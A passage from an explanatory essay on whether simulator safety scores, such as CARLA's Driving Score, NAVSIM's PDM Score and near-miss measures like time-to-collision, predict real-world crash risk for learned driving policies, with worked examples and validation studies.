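# How well simulator safety scores predict real-world risk for learned driving policies

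## From a simulator score to a risk on the road

A learned driving policy is a program that steers, brakes and accelerates a vehicle using a trained model, not only hand-written rules. Developers test these policies in simulators long before the vehicles have driven enough on real roads to show how often they crash. The simulator penalizes the policy for unsafe events, such as hitting something, leaving the road or coming too close to another road user, and the resulting number is called a safety cost. It is a proxy metric for harm on real roads, which is too rare or too expensive to measure. The evidence on whether a low safety cost in simulation means few crashes in traffic is uneven.

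### How learned policies are trained and tested

Most learned policies start from imitation. Engineers record human drivers and train a model to reproduce their actions from the same camera images. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, still describe this as the dominant method. Its main weakness, they explain, is that errors compound. Recordings of competent drivers contain few examples of a car drifting towards the kerb, so a policy that makes a small steering error ends up in a position its training data hardly cover and makes a larger error there. In their view, more recordings of ordinary driving do not fix this.

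The main alternative is reinforcement learning, which uses the simulator for training as well as testing. The policy drives in simulation, receiving rewards for progress and penalties for collisions, and training adjusts it to raise the total. In one variant, self-play, every vehicle in the scene runs a copy of the same policy, which often produces conflicts that are rare in recordings of human driving. Companies combine these methods. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the driverless-taxi company trains its driving model by reinforcement learning in simulation, where a second model, the "Critic", grades the driving. A separate layer on board the car checks each planned path.

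Tests of driving policies are either open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop test scores the policy's plan against a recorded human drive, and the plan does not change what the policy receives next. If the plan veers towards the kerb, the next image still comes from the human's well-centred drive, so errors can't compound. A closed-loop test carries out the policy's actions, so an error changes what the policy receives next. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) treats closed-loop simulation as the gold standard for judging driving competence.

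In some tests, the policy controls its own car while the other traffic only replays a recording. If the policy brakes earlier than the human did, a following car will run into it. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the open-source driving software openpilot, uses a test of this kind with ten simulation steps per second. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls replay with traffic that doesn't react "open-loop", but by the definitions used here, a test is closed-loop if the policy moves its own car.

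### The kinds of simulator

In a hand-built simulator, such as the widely used CARLA, people model the streets, vehicles and weather. This gives them full control, but the rendered images often differ from what a real camera records, as *Point as Skeleton* (2026) notes. Some researchers do without realistic images. The simulator that Rowe and colleagues built draws road users as plain boxes, which lets it run about 50,000 simulated driving steps per second on one graphics processor, but they must then adapt the policy's vision to real images.

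Log replay reruns a recorded real drive with the policy in control, so the situations actually occurred and each simulated result has a real counterpart. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly, for anything from open-loop scoring of recorded scenes to closed-loop runs with reactive traffic and newly computed sensor data.

When a policy leaves the recorded path during replay, the simulator has to produce camera images that were never recorded. The survey *3D and 4D World Modeling* (2025) divides the methods for doing this into two families. Neural reconstruction fits a three-dimensional model to the recorded images and renders the scene from the new position. It works well close to the original path, but Waymo (2026), introducing its own World Model, reports that the images break down when the simulated route differs too much from the recorded drive, because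 the recording lacks the necessary views. Generative world models learn from large amounts of video how scenes look and change, and produce the next images from the policy's actions and a layout of the road. Waymo uses one to simulate a tornado and an encounter with an elephant. Away from any recording, the model invents plausible images, but there are no real ones to check them against.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) compares the two families directly. NVIDIA's researchers ran four policies through 501 scenes of 20 seconds each, once with reconstructed images and once with generated ones, and kept the traffic, physics and starting positions the same. The four policies ranked in the same order by total incidents both times. NVIDIA takes this as direct evidence that the generated world is a faithful proxy for the real one, which seems too strong. The experiment compared one simulator with another,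 but the reality gap, meaning the difference between how a policy behaves in a simulator and in the same situation on a real road, can only be measured with real driving. Three of the four policies were also the same model with four, two and one cameras, and most simulators would probably rank those correctly. The count left out incidents more than 4 metres from the recorded path, so it covered the zone where reconstruction works best.

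### Why miles alone are not enough

Simulation would matter much less if developers could simply drive and count. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out for the RAND Corporation how far they would have to go. Suppose a policy causes p deaths per mile. The chance that it covers n miles without a death is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is very nearly e^(−pn). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, a tester needs so many death-free miles that a policy with rate p would have had only a 5% chance of such a clean record. Setting e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, or about 3, and therefore

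n ≈ 3/p.

The human benchmark was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rate for American drivers in 2013. With that rate, the formula gives 275 million miles, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

This figure is a lower bound because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. By the same reasoning, a single death raises the requirement to roughly 435 million miles. Estimating the rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below a limit, requires observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Milder outcomes require far less driving. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the 3/p rule requires about 4 million miles without an injury.

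Waymo had passed 200 million driverless miles by August 2026, so the smallest of these totals is now within reach of a large fleet. But Waymo accumulated those miles after deployment and over many versions of its software. A developer choosing between two new versions has no such miles for either one.

Others object that the calculation considers only mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a posting to a mailing list on system safety, points out that nobody would develop a vehicle without precautions that justify some confidence before it reaches the road. Its author and colleagues therefore asked how much driving adds to that confidence, and found that strong claims were still hard to prove. If anything, this makes the evidence gathered before road driving more important, and a good part of that evidence comes from simulation.

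In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) call the attempt to prove safety by field testing alone the "approval trap". They describe the method behind the approval of BMW's first eyes-off system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. To avoid the trap, they test the parts separately and combine the results. In a simplified example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. Over 1,000 encounters, the first sensor never misses the pedestrian, the second misses once and the third misses twice. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that the car does not brake comes to about 1.1 in 100,000. Supporting the same figure by testing only the whole car would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure. The hundredfold reduction in test encounters depends on the independence assumption,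 and weather that degrades two sensors at once would undo much of it.

### Risk as a sum over situations

Simulation makes a similar trade. It avoids waiting for rare events by splitting the risk into pieces that can be estimated separately:

risk = sum over all situations of (exposure × chance of a crash × severity).

Exposure is how often the vehicle meets the situation per mile driven. The chance of a crash is how likely this particular policy is to crash in that situation. Severity is the average harm from a crash of that kind. The formula follows the usual engineering idea of risk as expected harm. Car industry safety standards likewise define risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. However, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, found that several of the terms behind that definition were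 circular or undefined.

Each factor needs its own source of data. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) assigns an exposure to each general type of scenario, where a scenario is a traffic situation described so that it can be run as a test. It then assigns a probability to each concrete version of that scenario, with its own speeds and distances. The chance of a crash is therefore an average over many versions. For severity, *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) uses the change in speed during the collision, which crash statistics link to a range of injuries.

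The following example uses invented numbers for a policy that meets only three situations.

| Situation | Encounters per million miles | Chance of a crash per encounter | Serious injuries per crash | Crashes per million miles | Serious injuries per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes hard | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 5,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
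| Pedestrian steps out at night | 50 | 1 in 500 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | | 1.3 | 0.08 |

The pedestrian case makes up a third of one percent of the encounters but more than 60% of the harm. An error in any factor affects the total in proportion to its situation's share of the harm. If pedestrians step out three times as often as the developer assumed, the total rises from 0.08 to 0.18 serious injuries per million miles. The same error for hard braking would raise it only to 0.10.

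An error in the chance of a crash works the same way. If the simulator renders the pedestrian too clearly, and the true chance is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 500, the total harm rises to 0.28, three and a half times the estimate, while the number of crashes rises only from 1.3 to 1.7. An error in severity changes the harm without changing the number of crashes. If crashes in left turns injure three times as many people as assumed, the total harm rises to 0.12.

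The factors are also less separate than the formula suggests. An earlier study took its exposure figures from experienced human drivers on a fixed route, but Putze and colleagues object that exposure depends on the driving system too. A policy that keeps a long following distance faces fewer emergencies when the car ahead brakes, and one that hesitates at junctions may have more impatient drivers behind it.

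Waymo (2020), for example, described "simulated deployments", which estimate how a version of the software would perform without a human driver in a given operating domain (the places, speeds, weather and times in which the system is meant to drive). One variant reruns recorded drives with the new software. In the other, the software drives real roads under supervision, and engineers simulate only what would have happened if the human had not taken over. Both take their mix of situations from real driving, which reduces the exposure problem. The company then compared collision rates at each level of severity with human benchmarks. It did not consider either simulation or real driving enough on its own to decide that a system was ready.

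### Three meanings of "predicts"

The claim that a simulator score predicts real safety may mean that the score ranks policies correctly, gives the right crash rate, or predicts the worst failures. A score can do one of these and fail at the others.

A simulator that overstates every policy's crash rate tenfold still ranks them correctly, even though every rate is wrong. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of surgical robots, therefore measures ranking and bias separately. Its ranking measure penalises a simulator for putting two policies in the wrong order, and the penalty grows with the real difference between them. Its measure of bias, the mean bias error, is the average of the simulated success rate minus the real one.

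*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compared a generative simulator's predictions for robot arms with more than 1,600 real trials across eight policies and five tasks. On ordinary tasks the simulator ranked the policies accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. Separately, the team searched the simulated world for unsafe behaviour and reproduced some of what it found on real robots. Such a search can show that a dangerous failure exists but not how often it would occur, because the team picked scenes for their hazards rather than their frequency.

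In driving, simulated and real-world crash rates can differ enormously. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* reports that a new policy cut collisions in simulated test scenes from 6.9% to 4.2%. If those are shares of 20-second scenes, as in the company's simulator comparison, the policies collided about once every five to eight minutes. Kalra and Paddock cite a rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles for American drivers, or about one every 21,000 hours at 25 miles per hour. Reported crashes are not the same as simulated contacts, and test scenes need not resemble average driving, so the percentages are not a forecast of road risk, though the new policy may still be better than the old one.

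Even the ranking of policies depends on what the score counts. Suppose a second policy in the example above has half as many crashes behind braking cars as the first, but twice as many with pedestrians. It has fewer crashes per million miles (0.9 against 1.3) but more serious injuries (0.125 against 0.08). A score that counts collisions would rank this more dangerous policy as safer, even if the simulator got every crash rate right. Luo and colleagues, whose method estimates average performance, caution that measuring the extremes and targeting known failure modes are separate parts of validation.

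Which meaning matters depends on the decision. An engineer choosing between two versions of the software needs only a reliable ranking, provided the score measures the right harm. Removing the human driver requires an estimate of the rate of harm, and some assurance about failures nobody has anticipated. Waymo argues that only driverless miles reveal some of these situations, because simulations and human supervisors may mask them. The company has a commercial interest in the value of its own mileage, but the sum supports its argument, because a situation missing from the simulator adds nothing to the simulated risk, however much harm it does on the road.

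## What simulators count as a safety cost

A car can avoid crashing by never moving, so anyone who scores safety in a simulator has to weigh it against progress. Researchers who train policies under safety requirements usually measure the two separately and cap the safety cost. The main driving benchmarks combine them in a single score.

### A limit on expected cost

The usual starting point in safe reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process. At each time step t the policy takes an action and the simulator returns two numbers, a reward r_t for getting on with the task and a cost c_t for anything unsafe. Over an episode of T steps, the aim is to

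maximise E[r_1 + … + r_T] while keeping E[c_1 + … + c_T] ≤ d,

where E is the average over many episodes and d is a limit that the designer chooses.

Many researchers test their methods on OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) or its successor. A simulated robot crosses a cluttered floor to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box, and must avoid danger zones, fragile objects, pillars and moving obstacles. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei set the cost to 1 for any step with any kind of unsafe interaction, and to 0 otherwise. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25 per episode, so a robot can do something unsafe in 2.5% of its steps on average and still pass.

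Why not simply subtract a penalty from the reward? Ray and colleagues point out that nobody can work out beforehand which penalty produces a given level of safety. If it is too small the policy behaves dangerously, and if it is too large the policy may learn nothing. The Lagrange multiplier, written λ, lets training find the penalty instead. Training looks for the policy that maximises, and the λ ≥ 0 that minimises,

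expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d).

In practice, the method alternates between improving the policy on reward minus λ times cost and adjusting λ in proportion to how far the new cost exceeds d. Suppose episodes cost 45 on average, the limit d is 25 and the step size is 0.01. Then λ rises by 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, and each unsafe step cancels 0.2 more reward than before. If the cost later drops to 15, λ falls by 0.1 and the policy can take more risks again. When taking risks earns more reward, the method therefore pulls the cost towards the limit rather than towards zero.

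Enforcing the limit can greatly reduce performance. Across 18 Safety Gym tasks, adding the multiplier to PPO, a standard training algorithm, removed about 97% of the excess over the limit but also 76% of the reward. On the tasks with a four-legged robot, it removed essentially all of the reward.

The multiplier doesn't keep the cost exactly at the limit either. In the successor, *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that the cost swings around the limit during training. In their tests, PPO with a multiplier ended at 1.5 times the limit with one robot and 0.39 times with another on the same kind of navigation task. Adjusting λ with a PID controller, which also accounts for past errors and the current trend, reduced the swings.

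Ray and colleagues address the more basic objection that someone still has to write the cost function, and that an error in it produces an unsafe policy that satisfies its constraint. They reply that training can learn costs from human judgements, and that a rule such as "do not strike a person" carries over from one task to another. That seems right, but it doesn't justify a cost function that assigns the same cost to nudging a vase as to hitting a moving obstacle.

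### The Driving Score

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* defines a route's score as the share of the route completed times a penalty for infractions. Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short CARLA routes covering 44 kinds of traffic situation, works the same way. As *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* sets it out,

Driving Score = average over routes of (percentage completed × p₁ × p₂ × …),

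with one factor p for each infraction. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.50, hitting a vehicle by 0.60 and running a red light by 0.70. A completed route with one vehicle collision and one red light scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42.

These factors determine how infractions weigh against each other, and some of the results are odd. A car that runs two red lights scores 49, slightly worse than one that hits a pedestrian and scores 50. A car that drives half the route faultlessly and then stops also scores 50. Under the stricter of two protocols in use, each infraction for driving too slowly multiplies the score by 0.70, so two of them also lower it more than hitting a pedestrian does. Bench2Drive's own protocol reports slow driving separately and allows more time. The policy Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under the strict protocol and 73.86 under the lenient one.

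Multiplying penalties also shrinks scores quickly. On CARLA's long leaderboard routes, of 7 to 10 kilometres, repeated infractions push most policies' scores close to zero, which makes the policies hard to tell apart. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives a gentler penalty, 1/(1 + Σ c_j n_j), where n_j is the number of infractions of type j and c_j is a coefficient for how serious that type is. With an illustrative coefficient of 1, three collisions leave a quarter of the score, whereas multiplying by 0.5 for each collision would leave an eighth.

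Papers also define "success" differently. Bench2Drive's success rate is the share of routes completed without any infraction, whereas *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) counts any completed route. A completed route that includes a collision is therefore a success only under the second definition.

### The PDM Score and its extension

NAVSIM is a benchmark built on recorded drives. In the original version, described in *NAVSIM* (2024), the policy receives real sensor data once and plans the next four seconds. A simple vehicle model then follows that plan on a map seen from above, in steps of a tenth of a second, while the other traffic replays its recorded movements. The policy gets no new images on the way, so this is an open-loop test even though the software simulates the outcome. The result is the Predictive Driver Model (PDM) Score:

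PDM Score = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 2 C + 5 EP)/12.

The extended score adds further rules and splits up the comfort term. *SimWAM* (2026) writes it out as

The Extended PDM Score is NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC)/16. The four multipliers are no at-fault collisions (NC), drivable area compliance (DAC), driving direction compliance (DDC) and traffic light compliance (TLC), so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. The weighted average covers ego progress (EP), time to collision (TTC), lane keeping (LK), history comfort (HC) and extended comfort (EC).

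| Part | Condition for full marks | Possible values | Role in PDM Score | Role in extended score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC, no at-fault collision | No collision for which the policy's car is to blame | 0 (road user hit), 0.5 (static object hit), 1 | Multiplier | Multiplier |
| DAC, drivable area | Car stays on the drivable area | 0 or 1 | Multiplier | Multiplier |
| DDC, driving direction | No driving on the wrong side | 0, 0.5 or 1 | None | Multiplier |
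| TLC, traffic lights | No traffic light violation | 0 or 1 | None | Multiplier |
| TTC, time-to-collision | Never below a set threshold | 0 or 1 | Weight 5 | Weight 5 |
| EP, ego progress | As much progress as a rule-based planner could safely make | 0 to 1 | Weight 5 | Weight 5 |
| C, comfort | Acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) within limits | 0 or 1 | Weight 2 | Replaced by HC |
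| HC, history comfort | As C, but including the motion just before the plan | 0 or 1 | None | Weight 2 |
| EC, extended comfort | Successive plans have similar acceleration and jerk | 0 or 1 | None | Weight 2 |
| LK, lane keeping | No long spell far from the lane's centre (junctions exempt) | 0 or 1 | None | Weight 2 |

A plan with progress of 0.6 and full marks elsewhere has a PDM Score of (5 + 2 + 3)/12 = 0.83. If the car comes too close to another vehicle, TTC drops to 0 and the score falls to (0 + 2 + 3)/12 = 0.42. A car that stands still, with no progress but full marks elsewhere, gets 7/12 = 0.58.

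In the extended score, the same two plans get 0.88 and 0.56. Failing the time-to-collision term now lowers the score by at most 5/16 instead of 5/12, because lane keeping and the two comfort terms together weigh more than it does. Someone had to choose that term's weight before any score could be computed, and whether a low time-to-collision predicts crashes is a separate question. NAVSIM's developers took the original weights from an existing planner and an earlier competition. They found that equal weights would have left the top three places in their 2024 challenge unchanged, but this gives little reassurance beyond those three entries.

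The extended score also has a human filter, so a policy isn't penalised for breaking a rule if the recorded human driver broke the same rule in the same scene. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) introduced the filter in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* to excuse labelling errors and sensible manoeuvres, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. They concede that it may also hide real failures, since human driving isn't always safe.

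Cao and colleagues later added a second stage, which tests whether the policy can recover from a small deviation. They prepared synthetic camera views from positions around the point the human driver reached after four seconds, for instance up to 2 metres to either side, and the policy plans again from each view. The software averages the second-stage scores, giving most weight to starting points close to where the policy's first plan ended, and multiplies the average by the first-stage score. A policy with 0.8 in the first stage and a weighted average of 0.7 in the second gets 0.56. The surrounding vehicles now react to the policy.

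Published scores with the same name are not always comparable. *DriveFuture* (2026) reports two versions of the extended score, one from before a correction to the human filter and one from after. Cao and colleagues discourage single-stage results on the older test scenes, but papers still report them, including *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (November 2026).

The two-stage leaderboard of March 2026 shows how the weights can decide a ranking. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that receives the true positions of other road users, led with 56.6 out of 100. SimScale, a learned policy that works from sensor data, scored 53.2. SimScale passed the TTC test more often (99.5% against 93.5% in the first stage) and was slightly better at staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. It lost mostly on progress, with about 70% against 100%. PDM-Closed's 100% is expected because NAVSIM measures every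 entry's progress against that planner. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the score tracks performance on real roads.

### What the scores leave out

None of these scores depends on how hard the car hits something. In the Driving Score, a vehicle collision multiplies the score by 0.60 at both walking pace and motorway speed. NAVSIM gives a plan zero whether it would graze a cyclist or run one over. An older CARLA benchmark, documented in CARLA's *Driving Benchmark Performance Metrics*, counted only collisions above a set impact and weighted them all equally. Severity is not hard to measure in a simulator. Foretellix's *Introduction to Safety Metrics*, the manual of a commercial testing tool, has a separate class of severity measures, including the change in speed during a crash and the direction of the force. These measures could supply the severity factor in the risk sum.

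The scores also leave out exposure, which is how often drivers meet each situation. Bench2Drive has an average of five routes for each of its 44 situations, whether they are common or rare. NAVSIM selects scenes for difficulty and excludes those that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction. It also excludes every scene in which the human driver scored below 0.8, mainly to remove faulty labels. But a human who fails the TTC part can score no more than 7/12, so this rule also removes every scene in which the recorded driver came too close to another vehicle. Human drivers get perfect safety marks on the benchmark because of this selection.

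The scores treat fault differently. The Driving Score's factors depend on what the car hit, not on who caused the collision. NAVSIM does not penalize collisions that happen while the policy's car is stationary, or certain collisions from behind. That is fair when the following car is a recording and cannot brake, but it also means that a policy is penalized little for stopping abruptly in front of someone. The *NAVSIM* paper acknowledges that the scene behind the car hardly affects the score, and suggests this as a reason a model with only forward-facing cameras did about as well (83.8) as models with cameras all round (83.4 and 84.0).

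Simulator scores give little weight to what happens after a crash, or reward the wrong response. In NAVSIM, the plan ends after four seconds. In CARLA, the drive continues, but a car that stands still for more than three minutes ends its route as "blocked". A car that hits a pedestrian halfway along its route and stops for good, as the law would normally require, therefore scores 50 × 0.50 = 25, while one that drives on to its destination scores 100 × 0.50 = 50.

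### Equal averages, unequal tails

Assigning higher costs to worse crashes would account for severity, but averaging those costs can still hide the worst outcomes. The following example uses invented costs of this kind to compare two policies.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a crash | 10% | 0.1% |
| Cost of each crash | 10 (a scrape) | 1,000 (a severe crash) |
| Expected cost per episode | 1 | 1 |
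| Average cost of the worst 10% of episodes | 10 | 10 |
| Average cost of the worst 1% of episodes | 10 | 100 |
| Expected cost if every crash counts as 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

A limit on expected cost does not distinguish the two policies, although only B ever crashes severely. Conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst fraction α of episodes, does. In the worst 1% of B's episodes, one in ten is a severe crash with a cost of 1,000 and the rest are uneventful, so the average is 100, ten times the figure for A. At α = 10%, the two policies look the same again. A tail measure also helps little if the cost ignores severity. If every crash counts as 1, B looks a hundred times safer than A on average and still looks safer in the worst 1%.

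Tail measures also require a lot of data. In a test of 1,000 episodes, B has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of finishing without a crash, in which case its measured tail is zero.

Ray and colleagues mentioned conditional value at risk as a possible constraint, along with a direct limit on the probability that the total cost exceeds some level. They chose expected cost for their benchmark, and Ji and colleagues kept it. Some later work looks beyond the average. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also reports the maximum cost, and found that the methods it used for comparison broke the limit in most episodes on Safety Gym tasks. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit to zero and reports a safety probability, the chance that an episode incurs no cost at all. This is stricter than allowing an average cost of 25, but it doesn't measure how badly an episode goes wrong. The bar is also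 still low, since a method needs a safety probability of only 50% to compete for the best reward.

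## Whether near misses predict crashes

Near misses are far more common than crashes, so a test that counts them needs much less driving to tell two policies apart. Engineers therefore often replace crash counts with surrogate safety measures, which record how close road users came to a crash. The time-to-collision term in NAVSIM's score is one example. These measures are only useful if a policy with fewer near misses also has fewer crashes. The evidence for this is moderate at best, and most of it comes from human drivers.

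### How to measure a near miss

Traffic engineers call a near miss a conflict, meaning that two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction. Time-to-collision (TTC) is the number of seconds they have left. For a car following another in the same lane,

TTC = gap / closing speed,

where the gap is the distance between the bumpers and the closing speed is how much faster the car behind is going. If the car behind isn't faster, TTC is infinite.

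Required deceleration is how hard the car behind must brake, starting immediately, to come down to the speed of the car ahead before touching it:

required deceleration = (closing speed)² / (2 × gap).

Post-encroachment time (PET) is for paths that cross, as at a junction. It is the time between one road user leaving the spot where the paths cross and the other arriving there:

PET = arrival time of the second − departure time of the first.

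If one car clears a spot at 10.0 seconds and another reaches it at 11.2 seconds, the post-encroachment time (PET) is 1.2 seconds. An observer can time this directly, without assuming what the drivers would have done next. A PET of zero or less means a collision.

Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s is 15 metres behind a car travelling at 10 m/s. The closing speed is 10 m/s, so the time to collision (TTC) is 15/10 = 1.5 seconds and the required deceleration is 10²/(2 × 15) = 3.3 m/s². This is firm braking, but well below the roughly 8 m/s² a car can manage on a dry road. If both the gap and the closing speed double, TTC is still 1.5 seconds, but the required deceleration rises to 20²/(2 × 30) = 6.7 m/s². If the car instead follows 3 metres behind at the same speed as the car ahead, TTC is infinite and the required deceleration is zero, although the driver could hardly avoid a crash if the car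 ahead braked hard.

Many studies count a conflict when TTC falls below 1.5 seconds, but Anis, Li and colleagues (2024) use 3 seconds in *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety*. No threshold suits all traffic. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* that a TTC of 3 seconds can be dangerous on a motorway but normal for a car slowing for a junction. A PET of 2 seconds may be risky between cars but is not unusual between cyclists. For required deceleration, the obvious threshold is the hardest braking the car can manage.

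TTC can also miss a crash altogether. In *Safety Metrics Assessment Using Logged Vehicle Trajectory Data*, Yan, Feng and colleagues compared it with two newer real-time metrics on three simulated scenarios, two of which ended in a crash. They replayed each drive to find the moment from which no steering or braking could have prevented the crash, given what the other vehicle actually did. A good metric should raise an alarm by then. TTC, with the alarm set at 1 second, missed both crashes. In one, a car cut in from the next lane, so the TTC calculation did not yet include it as the car ahead. In the other, two cars moved into the same lane at once, and the one in front was faster, so TTC was infinite.

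The newer metrics also failed in some cases. The PEGASUS Criticality Metric, which calculates how hard the car must brake or steer if everyone else keeps their speed and heading, missed the same two crashes. MPrISM, which assumes the other driver does the worst thing possible, caught the cut-in but missed the other crash, and raised a false alarm during a harmless overtaking manoeuvre. We can't estimate a miss rate from three selected cases, but they show that a policy can have a clean TTC record until it is too late to avoid a crash.

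Some of these errors come from treating traffic as movement along a single line. *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics* (Li, Anis and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary time to collision (TTC) with a version that models movement in three dimensions. Ordinary TTC could be off by 300% for values above 1.5 seconds and by about 20% below that. The error is smaller for the more dangerous encounters, but it still moves some of them across the threshold.

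### From near misses to crash rates

The simplest way to estimate crashes from near misses, or conflicts, is to divide the number of conflicts by a fixed ratio of conflicts to crashes. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)* describes software that searches simulated traffic for conflicts. In a test at signalised intersections, there were about 20,000 simulated conflicts for every real crash. By that ratio, an intersection with 200,000 simulated conflicts a year would have about ten crashes a year.

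The same test suggests that the ratio is not really fixed. It varied with the type of conflict, and the curve that the researchers fitted to the data was

crashes per year = 0.119 × (conflicts per hour)^1.419.

On this curve, an intersection with four times as many conflicts has about seven times as many crashes. Cavadas, Lima Azevedo and colleagues (2018) object in *Road safety of passing maneuvers* that it is hard to ensure such ratios stay stable, and that the ratios hardly reflect how crashes physically happen.

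Songchitruksa and Tarko, in *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, developed an alternative that needs no crash records. It relies on extreme value theory, which scientists also use to estimate the highest sea level to expect in a century from a shorter record. The observer divides the time into blocks, for example of 15 minutes, and keeps only the closest near miss in each. Reversing the sign, so that z = −TTC, makes larger values more dangerous and puts a crash at zero. The next step is to fit the curve

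G(z) = exp{−[1 + k(z − m)/s]^(−1/k)},

which gives the probability that the worst near miss in a block is no worse than z. Here m sets where the values lie, s how widely they spread, and k how quickly the extreme values die out. The chance of a crash in a block is then 1 − G(0), and adding this up over all blocks gives the expected number of crashes. Songchitruksa and Tarko used PET instead of TTC, but the calculation is the same.

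The curve is mathematically justified because the largest of many independent values tends towards this form under fairly general conditions. But the estimated chance of a crash depends heavily on k. If m = −2 seconds and s = 0.5, the closest encounter in a typical block has a TTC of about 2 seconds. With k = −0.1, the expression in square brackets is 1 − 0.1 × 2/0.5 = 0.6. Its tenth power is 0.006, so the chance of a crash is about 0.6% per block. The table gives the results for other values of k. The last column assumes 17,651 blocks, the number of 15-minute daytime blocks in one year, based on the average of 12.09 daytime hours a day in Songchitruksa and Tarko's study.

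| k | Chance of a crash per block | Expected crashes in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.4% | 600 |
| 0 | 1.8% | 320 |
| −0.1 | 0.60% | 106 |
| −0.2 | 0.03% | 6 |
| −0.25 or lower | 0 | 0 |

At k = −0.25 the curve ends exactly at zero, and at lower values of k it ends before reaching a crash, so crashes become impossible by assumption.

Real data rarely determine k this precisely. Songchitruksa and Tarko filmed intersections in Indiana for eight hours each and fitted the curve at 12 of them. Their estimates of k ranged from −0.83 to 0.03, with standard errors between 0.06 and 0.23, typically about 0.1. In the example, an error of that size, from k = −0.1 to k = −0.2, changes the expected number of crashes by a factor of 19. At the intersection with k = −0.83, the smallest gap the model predicted in four years was 2.4 seconds, so it predicted no crashes.

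More data would make the estimates more precise. In a simulation experiment, the researchers found that a few weeks of observation would give estimates about as precise as three years of crash counts. Weeks of driving are easy to generate in a simulator, but the estimate then depends on how realistic the simulated near misses are. Developers can also simulate rare crashes more directly with importance sampling, which generates dangerous cases more often than they occur and then corrects the estimate for the difference.

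### Comparisons with recorded crashes

The Federal Highway Administration compared simulated conflicts with insurance claims at 83 four-way signalised intersections in British Columbia. Researchers simulated the morning peak at each intersection in the traffic simulator VISSIM and counted the conflicts. Intersections with more conflicts tended to have more crashes, but the rank correlation was only 0.463. The number of conflicts explained 41% of the variation in crashes.

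A model that used only the average daily traffic explained 68%. The comparison somewhat favors the traffic model, because its figures covered whole days throughout the year, while the simulation covered only the morning peak. The agency adds that 41% is within the range that several other studies found for traffic volume. Even so, busy intersections have more conflicts and more crashes, so volume alone may account for much of the correlation. Two driving policies tested on the same routes meet the same amount of traffic, so the part of the correlation that comes from volume doesn't help in choosing between them. The results from the 83 intersections are not enough to tell how much of the correlation would remain without it.

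The simulation also produced too few conflicts between crossing paths, such as left turns in front of oncoming traffic, and these did not correlate significantly with crashes. An appendix to *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* lists the average hourly conflicts over five simulated hours at each intersection, and the first four intersections listed have no crossing conflicts. A University of British Columbia thesis, *Field validation for surrogate safety assessment methodology (SSAM) using a multi-purpose micro-simulation* (2006), found that changing the simulator's settings altered the number of conflicts considerably, and that simulated cars sometimes changed lanes abruptly for no clear reason.

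Switching to a different simulator changes the numbers even more. The Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) includes conflict counts for the same intersections and hours in four simulators. These are the totals for two of the intersections:

| Simulator | First: morning | First: midday | First: evening | Second: morning | Second: midday | Second: evening |
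|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISSIM | 85 | 84 | 47 | 181 | 215 | 214 |
| AIMSUN | 271 | 222 | 156 | 997 | 1,107 | 619 |
| Paramics | 427 | 209 | 118 | 565 | 708 | 485 |
| TEXAS | 2,178 | 1,359 | 878 | 2,242 | 5,173 | 4,652 |

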